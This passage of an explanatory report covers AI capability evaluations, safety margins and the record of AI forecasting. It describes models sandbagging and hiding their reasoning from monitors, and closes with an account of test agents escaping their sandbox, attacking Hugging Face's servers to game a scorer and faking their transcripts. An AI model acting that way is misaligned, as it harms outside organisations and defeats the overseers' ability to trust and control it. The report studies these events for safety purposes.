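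Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps, with an 81% to 96% probability that the effect was real, depending on the task.

The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only nine people across both groups finished, so the difference in completion rates could plausibly be anywhere from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. A 7-point advantage would mean that AI had doubled the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have a good (80%) chance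 of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The participants' skills and resources may also differ from a real attacker's. A determined attacker might practise for longer than a summer, recruit someone with experience or become much better at using AI. But the participants had a working laboratory, which a real attacker might struggle to find.

Findings on planning have changed faster. In 2024, as Anterola and colleagues recount, researchers at RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans that teams wrote with AI and without it. The more recent planning study cited by CSIS found a clear benefit from AI. It is easier to improve a written plan than someone's manual skills, and a plan is also far cheaper to test.

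### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

Anthropic first applied its lower biological threshold to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the novice trial began. It did so provisionally, as a precaution, because it could not rule out the capability. Later that year, OpenAI similarly said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached the High threshold but would treat the model as if it had.

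The wording has since become firmer. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said that it would "treat" the model as having reached the lower threshold. By 1 September 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model did have the capability and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users.)

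Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, though "with some uncertainty". It had already found the question harder for Mythos 5, released in June. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group, but did not think it could replace a rare specialist. In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capabilities.

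An example with invented ranges shows how "cannot rule out" differs from "has reached". Suppose a company sets its threshold at a twofold improvement in people's performance, and runs a trial:

| Result of the trial | 95% range | What the company can say |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 to 1.6 | Ruled out, for the methods tried |
| 1.97 times | 1.5 to 2.6 | Cannot rule it out |
| 2.6 times | 2.2 to 3.1 | Has reached the threshold |

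A poor test leaves a wide range of possible ability, so a company may be unable to rule out a capability that its model is nowhere near having. "Cannot rule out" therefore reflects the quality of the evidence as well as the model's ability. A better test could show either that the model has the capability or that it doesn't. OpenAI, for example, was at first unable to rule out Critical intrusion ability in Astra and later concluded that Astra had it.

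The same distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict between the novice trial and Anthropic's judgements. In 2025 Anthropic said it lacked proof of safety, and the trial did not provide that proof, because its range of plausible effects included a doubling. In 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim about much newer models, but claimed only that they can help. Such help can matter long before most novices can complete the task. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models, so the stronger claim rests largely on Anthropic's own tests and expert judgement.

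### When models become harder to monitor

All of this assumes that a model performs as well as it can. A model that recognised a test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The main safeguard has been to read the text a model writes as it works through a problem, because that text may reveal a plan to fail.

That safeguard is getting weaker. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling their written reasoning when asked to. AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

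OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar finding for Astra, which is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to underperform without being caught, it succeeded. These results mostly come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can deliberately underperform without being detected, but give no evidence that it has chosen to. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

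Still, a low score is now harder to interpret. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6's slightly weaker result in biology could be partly because the model recognised the trial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its own assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testers can make deliberate failure harder by training a model to do well on the task and then testing it again. They can also give more weight to successes, since a model that hasn't cheated or seen the answers cannot fake an ability it doesn't have.

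### Choosing a safety margin

Because scores understate ability and models keep improving, a company that waits for a test to show the dangerous level will act too late. It needs a warning mark below that level. The gap has to cover improvement before the next test, gains from better tools and errors in the test itself:

warning mark = dangerous level ÷ (growth before next test × gain from better tools × test error)

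Suppose a company tests its models every three months and they improve at the pace METR has measured since 2023, doubling every 131 days. They would then improve by a factor of about 1.6 between tests. If better tools might add a factor of 1.5 and the test could be wrong by a factor of 1.3, the combined factor is about 3.2, so the company should act when a model reaches about a third of the dangerous level. With monthly tests, growth between tests would fall to a factor of 1.17, and the company could wait until a model reached about 44% of the dangerous level. Testing more often makes a smaller margin safe, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about tools and test errors.

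Biology lacks a scale for this calculation, so companies there create a margin in cruder ways, such as treating a model as dangerous until they can show that it isn't. How much caution makes sense depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm from a dangerous model, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. So a company that cannot rule out danger may reasonably add safeguards even if it thinks the model is probably safe.

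Safeguards also burden users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed requests on certain topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% while still barring some work in virology and toxicology. Because Fable 5.1, released in September, was more capable, Anthropic kept a wide margin for computer intrusion and accepted that this would block some harmless work. Even so, the updated safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and they let all users look for security flaws in source code.

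False alarms are common because dangerous users are rare. Suppose 10 sessions in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 9 of them but also blocks 1% of harmless sessions, or about 10,000. If a looser filter blocked 85% fewer harmless sessions but caught only 8 dangerous ones, the company would have to decide whether sparing about 8,500 harmless sessions was worth letting one more dangerous session through. That depends on what the extra attacker could do, which is what the tests measure worst.

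Keeping a wide margin also takes time and compute. After the July break-in and the first signs of Astra's ability, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute being monitored, so a model run that costs $100 would cost about $120 with monitoring. A rival that skips monitoring can do about a fifth more work for the same money, so a company may find it hard to keep a wide margin if its rivals don't.

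A company can reduce the burden of safeguards on some users if it knows who they are. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedical research can apply for the version with looser safeguards. An approved vaccine laboratory would spend time applying but keep its access to the model. But each approval also reduces the safety margin, and the company has to be good at recognising impostors.

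## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, coding and hacking, while the leaders of AI companies have usually been somewhat too optimistic. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and tests of today's models cannot show when it will. Anyone who wants a date therefore has to judge forecasters by how well they predicted smaller advances.

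### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts on when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Machines did not reach that level by 2022, but this is hardly evidence for or against the experts, since their median forecast gave it only a 10% chance.

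Later surveys by the research group AI Impacts used a higher standard, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the median researcher gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 researchers answered nearly identical questions 14 months later, and the date moved to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2060 forecast was probably not very well founded, since it shifted by 13 years in 14 months.

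The answers also depend heavily on wording. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put full automation of labour 69 years later than the arrival of such machines. The time businesses would take to adopt the machines can hardly explain most of that gap, though some respondents may have allowed for it.

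Even with the same definition, forecasts differ depending on whether people name the year in which the chance reaches 50% or give the chance for a fixed year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, found this effect but could not explain it. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in framing can move the result by 10 to 15 years. Analysing the answers adds some uncertainty too. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose a curve to fit to them and a way to combine everyone's curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

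A newer survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), questions the same people repeatedly. Its panel consists of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

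The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For experts, this means only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). Combining their answers for 2050 and 2065 puts the year when AGI becomes more likely than not at roughly 2057.

Questions about what a panel will later believe are easy to misreport. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe such an error in the panel's first report, and the institute then corrected it.

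### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast and combines the results. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has a good record on precise, short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

Its definition of AGI is also a poor measure of whether AI can do remote work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the definition includes robotics, which remote work doesn't require. But it doesn't test for the ability to complete long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system might meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Many of the forecasts also seem to come from people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048.

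In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the best AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. AI systems may make forecasts much cheaper, but nobody yet knows how accurate they are on less conventional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy.

### Models based on compute

Another approach is to estimate how much compute AGI would need and then work out when developers could afford it. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, started from estimates of the human brain's computing power and gave a median date of about 2050. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than the model assumed, and analysts who later put newer data into similar models got dates around 2030.

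The weak point is the target. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands or more, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI. How much this matters depends on how fast compute grows:

error in years = log(error in compute needed) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than the estimate, the predicted date moves later by about ten years when compute doubles each year, but by only 4.3 years when it grows fivefold each year. Fast growth therefore makes these models less sensitive to their least certain input, provided that the growth continues.

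Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a very different method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and got a much lower chance. They listed ten things that would have to happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, including cheap robots, enough chips and power, and no derailment by war or regulation. They gave each step a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

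The method makes every assumption visible, but the product is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Ten steps at 80% each would give 11%. The forecast is also little help in judging dangerous capabilities, since an AI system does not need a cheap robot body to break into a computer network.

### METR's time horizons

Extending a trend needs no theory of how much compute intelligence requires. For AI agents, the most widely used trend is METR's time horizon, which METR estimates in four steps:

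1. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

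Here k controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If k is 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of 15 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of only about four minutes, though the curve may not be accurate at such extremes. An intruder who can keep trying may need only a 50% success rate, while a hospital would need a rate much closer to 99%. A model can therefore be useful for crime long before it is reliable enough for most professional work.

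In 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the 80% horizon at 30 minutes. Assuming it would double at the same pace, they concluded that AI could complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028. In May, METR estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. At seven months per doubling, that increase should have taken about 18 months. The 30-minute figure was probably already out of date in February, but the extrapolation was still too slow.

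The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did worse. Experts expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published Mythos Preview's result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, which would take until about March 2027 at the old pace or November 2026 at the faster pace METR has measured since 2023. Progress would have to slow sharply for the horizon to take until 2030 to reach eight hours.

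METR's method gets harder to use as models improve, because it needs tasks that the best models often fail. It is expensive to design week-long tasks and to measure how long experts take to complete them, so a test may contain only a few. A model with a true success rate of 50% on five tasks of about 20 hours each could easily complete anywhere from one to four of them by chance. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the test can give only a minimum for the model's time horizon. Even a precise estimate would cover mainly tidy software tasks, which don't involve the missing information and changing instructions of an ordinary job.

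### Forecasts that can be scored

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. On competition mathematics, forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. But AI improved less than they had predicted at recognizing images deliberately altered to fool it.

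Forecasters did better with a larger set of questions about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting human-level AI fairly soon:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software bugs fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
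| Professional computer-security challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer-use tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk rating to High | 30% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters underestimated the computer security test score more than any other. The median forecaster also thought OpenAI was unlikely to give a model a High rating for biology risk, which it did, and many doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help. OpenAI initially gave the rating as a precaution, so it shows how the company judged the risk rather than what a novice could do. Even so, forecasters erred toward too little concern in the two fields most relevant to catastrophe.

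Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 made short-term predictions about as accurately as those who expected it later, so short-term accuracy did little to show which group was right about the longer term. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores mean that AI can do a job.

Longer forecasts have been less accurate. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was 94% by September 2026. Todd, who also sits on the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

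Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so they are not a random sample. But the misses are large enough that a different selection would probably not reverse the conclusion for benchmarks.

### The mathematics results of 2026

The clearest surprise concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one had been solved before 2026. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave at most 30%. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

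On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to show that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite. Three days later, the Clay Institute said the problem "has apparently been settled".

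Scientific American explained that some mathematicians might disagree because the proof satisfied the problem as written but relied on an outside force that many experts leave out when they think about it. That objection became much weaker on 20 November, when Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof without the force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, in November.

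These results clearly meet the panel's condition, which counted substantial help from AI, but they may not meet stricter ones. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's solution as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, so the Metaculus question could stay open for some time.

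The proof came roughly a year after the survey, and this timing makes it more informative about the forecasts, although its occurrence alone does not prove that everyone who gave it less than 50% was wrong. Someone who gave 81% by 2040, and thought a solution equally likely in each of the 15 years if none had come before, would have given the first year about a 10% chance. On the same assumption, someone who gave 30% would have given it about 2%. The proof should have surprised both, but it was over four times as likely on the first view as on the second.

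The skill needed was also different from what benchmarks measure. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because coming up with new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers. The difference turned out to be small, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. New ideas may be harder to produce in fields where checking them takes months of laboratory work.

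### Forecasts that were too fast

Early predictions of human-level AI often failed because the technology developed more slowly than people expected. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions, which found that experts' forecasts were much like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

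More recently, some bold predictions by prominent people have failed. By early September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded four of five settled predictions as misses. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims and had graded only five, so its 20% success rate is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

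Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He argues that readers would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take between six and 18 months. By this account, the leaders mostly predicted advances too early, rather than misjudging what AI would eventually do.

Two important forecasts will soon be tested. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. The mathematics results come close to that level in one field. In November, though, OpenAI's agents were still failing most complex coding tasks in inference, and neither deadline has fully passed.

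People have also overestimated how useful AI is. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced software developers 19% slower, although the developers believed they had worked 20% faster. Those tools are old now, but the trial shows that even people who use AI every day can misjudge its effect on their work.

AI has not had large effects on economic growth or employment, as most forecasters in the panel correctly expected, according to Todd. This mainly counts against treating rapid progress on benchmarks as a forecast of rapid economic change. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that healthcare AI systems that perform well in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

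### Do the errors have a consistent direction?

Since about 2021, forecasts of what AI can do under test conditions have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. The errors were largest for competition mathematics, research mathematics and computer security, where a model gets quick and clear feedback on whether it has succeeded. Forecasts of robustness, public concern and practical usefulness have been more likely to overestimate the pace of change. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on people finding AI useful but still grew much faster than most forecasters expected.

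Part of the reason is that people find exponential growth unintuitive. Todd admits overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% early in a benchmark's life can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the same number of points each year will predict too little progress at first and may predict too much near the top of the scale, where the remaining questions are unusually hard or faulty.

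Moving every forecast a few years earlier would be a crude correction, because forecasters learn from their mistakes and may overreact. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters. Nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved AGI further away. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for instance, lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. But everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved AGI closer.

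The best way to judge forecasts of a dangerous capability is to check how closely the task resembles those on which forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Finding security flaws resembles them because success is easy to check and an AI agent can try thousands of times. A biological attack resembles them only in part. Planning one is similar to the written tests on which models have improved quickly, but the novice trial found no clear benefit from AI in completing the laboratory work.

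### Where forecasters stand in late 2026

The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, have changed twice. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027 as the date for an AI that a company would rather rely on than its entire human research staff. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

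Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They infer from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

But the estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Tadepalli attributes less than half of it to AI. If AI accounted for half of a twofold speed-up, measured in doublings, it would contribute a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. That would still be substantial, but it would be a weaker reason to expect automated research within a year.

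Others are worried about the next few years too. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said in a November lecture reported by Forbes Australia that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. The mathematics results were a major reason he changed his forecast.

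Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, still expects slower progress. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid cycle of self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These people disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are predicting different things. Christiano is warning about loss of control, Patel is forecasting ability, and Erdil's 2040 date is about the whole economy. Someone could consistently accept all three. But they do disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, and Erdil's 20% is high enough to matter even to people who think Erdil is right.

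Bengio and colleagues avoid a single date and present four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with close human support | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistance with structured computer work, but little ability to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
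| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with only general direction | Computer chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, with the ability to set and revise broad goals | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues considered all four scenarios plausible in February 2026 and did not assign them probabilities. Since then, models have come close to the software abilities in the first scenario, so that scenario now requires progress to stop almost immediately. METR's trend roughly implies the third scenario. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings from Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that length around September 2029. At METR's faster pace, they would reach it in mid-2028.

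### How forecasts affect what they predict

A forecast of AI progress can help bring that progress about. If investors expect AGI soon, they are more willing to pay for data centres, and talented people are more likely to join the companies building AGI. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. The chip industry turned it into a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they missed the target.

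Even a false belief can have this effect. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone else had resolved two Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong, but a week later OpenAI had a proof. The paper quotes an estimate that the work would have cost a customer roughly $22 million at retail prices. To predict the proof, a forecaster would have had to foresee both what the model could do and that a company would suddenly decide to spend so much on one problem.

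Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research in 2027, so they want developers to pause or slow down. If developers did so and automated research didn't arrive that year, the forecast would look wrong even if it would have come true otherwise. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving one date that assumes developers carry on as before and another that assumes they slow down.

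Shared expectations also make agreement between forecasters less informative. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models. But the people behind these methods read each other's work and often use the same data. For example, the first version of the AI Futures model relied on METR's time horizons, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. An error in METR's measurements could therefore affect several forecasts that look independent, and the investment decisions based on them.

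## Would there be a clear warning in time?

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts differ by decades. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no event before AGI itself would settle the disagreement. The best test of that argument so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems.

### Yudkowsky's argument

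Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. An alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicted that AI would have no equivalent. There would be plenty of signs that AGI was close, but nothing short of AGI itself would make it socially safe to act on them.

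There may not be a clear warning in time, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge how far away it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Outsiders do worse because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, and they don't have that knowledge. Researchers also judge how far away a breakthrough is by how hard their work feels today, although their tools keep improving. And when a computer does something impressive, critics can always reply that the task was easier than it looked, as they could when one beat the world chess champion in 1997.

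Yudkowsky suggested a way for people to check why they are waiting to act. They imagine that they and everyone else think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, and that everyone agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier in that case, their hesitation came from what other people might think rather than from doubt about the date.

### The smoke-filled room

The argument draws on a psychology experiment in which students completed questionnaires while smoke slowly filled the room (Latane and Darley, 1968, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*).

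| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
| Three students, no actors | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If students in groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone (75%), each group would have had a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of at least one student reporting it. Only 3 of the 24 students in the eight groups reported it, and only one did so in the first four minutes.

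Students who stayed put tended to say afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. They may have been hiding their fear to avoid looking foolish, or they may have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. Yudkowsky emphasises the first explanation, but the experiment fits both.

The analogy to AI is loose. The students were in the room for minutes, while people have argued about AI for years and can hear experts disagree in public. The analogy also combines the claim that the evidence of danger will stay unclear with the claim that people will fail to act together even when the evidence is clear. Either could be true without the other. Better tests might fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

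### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that even real fire alarms don't work that way. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm also rang, but people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats. A fire at a Woolworths shop in 1979 killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly been reluctant to leave before they had finished eating or paid. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep, or because a school or employer insists that everyone leave.

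Grace also argued that people rarely need a single decisive moment before they act on a risk. People took precautions over the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and early genetic engineering as evidence built up and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking first. One reader objected that this process had not stopped COVID-19 or global warming from getting as bad as they did. Grace counts both as risks that people treated with considerable caution. So they disagree partly about speed, since a society can take a danger seriously and still respond too late.

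Grace's most practical point is that people can build alarms. They can decide calmly, in advance, which sign should trigger which action, and give someone the authority to enforce the plan. An if-then commitment is one such alarm.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but they shared a service that supplied software packages.

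The problem began in training runs in May, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents that needed files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for each other on the package service. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

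The agents had a new message board by the next day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some agents assigned work to others, and some hurt their chances on their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

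On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. OpenAI says that by 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's first account said the agents had wanted secret information to cheat with, which suggested that they were after the answers, or flags. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the flags. The agents had read a paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

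OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives one reason for the agents' persistence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

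The agents also tampered with their own transcripts, developing a way to show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained such fakes. All the fakes the researchers noticed were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, though they could have missed more convincing ones.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover, agreed the list of questions with them and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves, and their work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. The evidence about those comes mostly from OpenAI, but much of it embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable.

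### What changed, and what didn't

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It used its two-week training pause in August to strengthen its security. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

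Other companies checked their own records. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, and that Meta disclosed another case on 6 August. This resembles the process Grace described, in which one person mentions smoke and others start looking for a fire.

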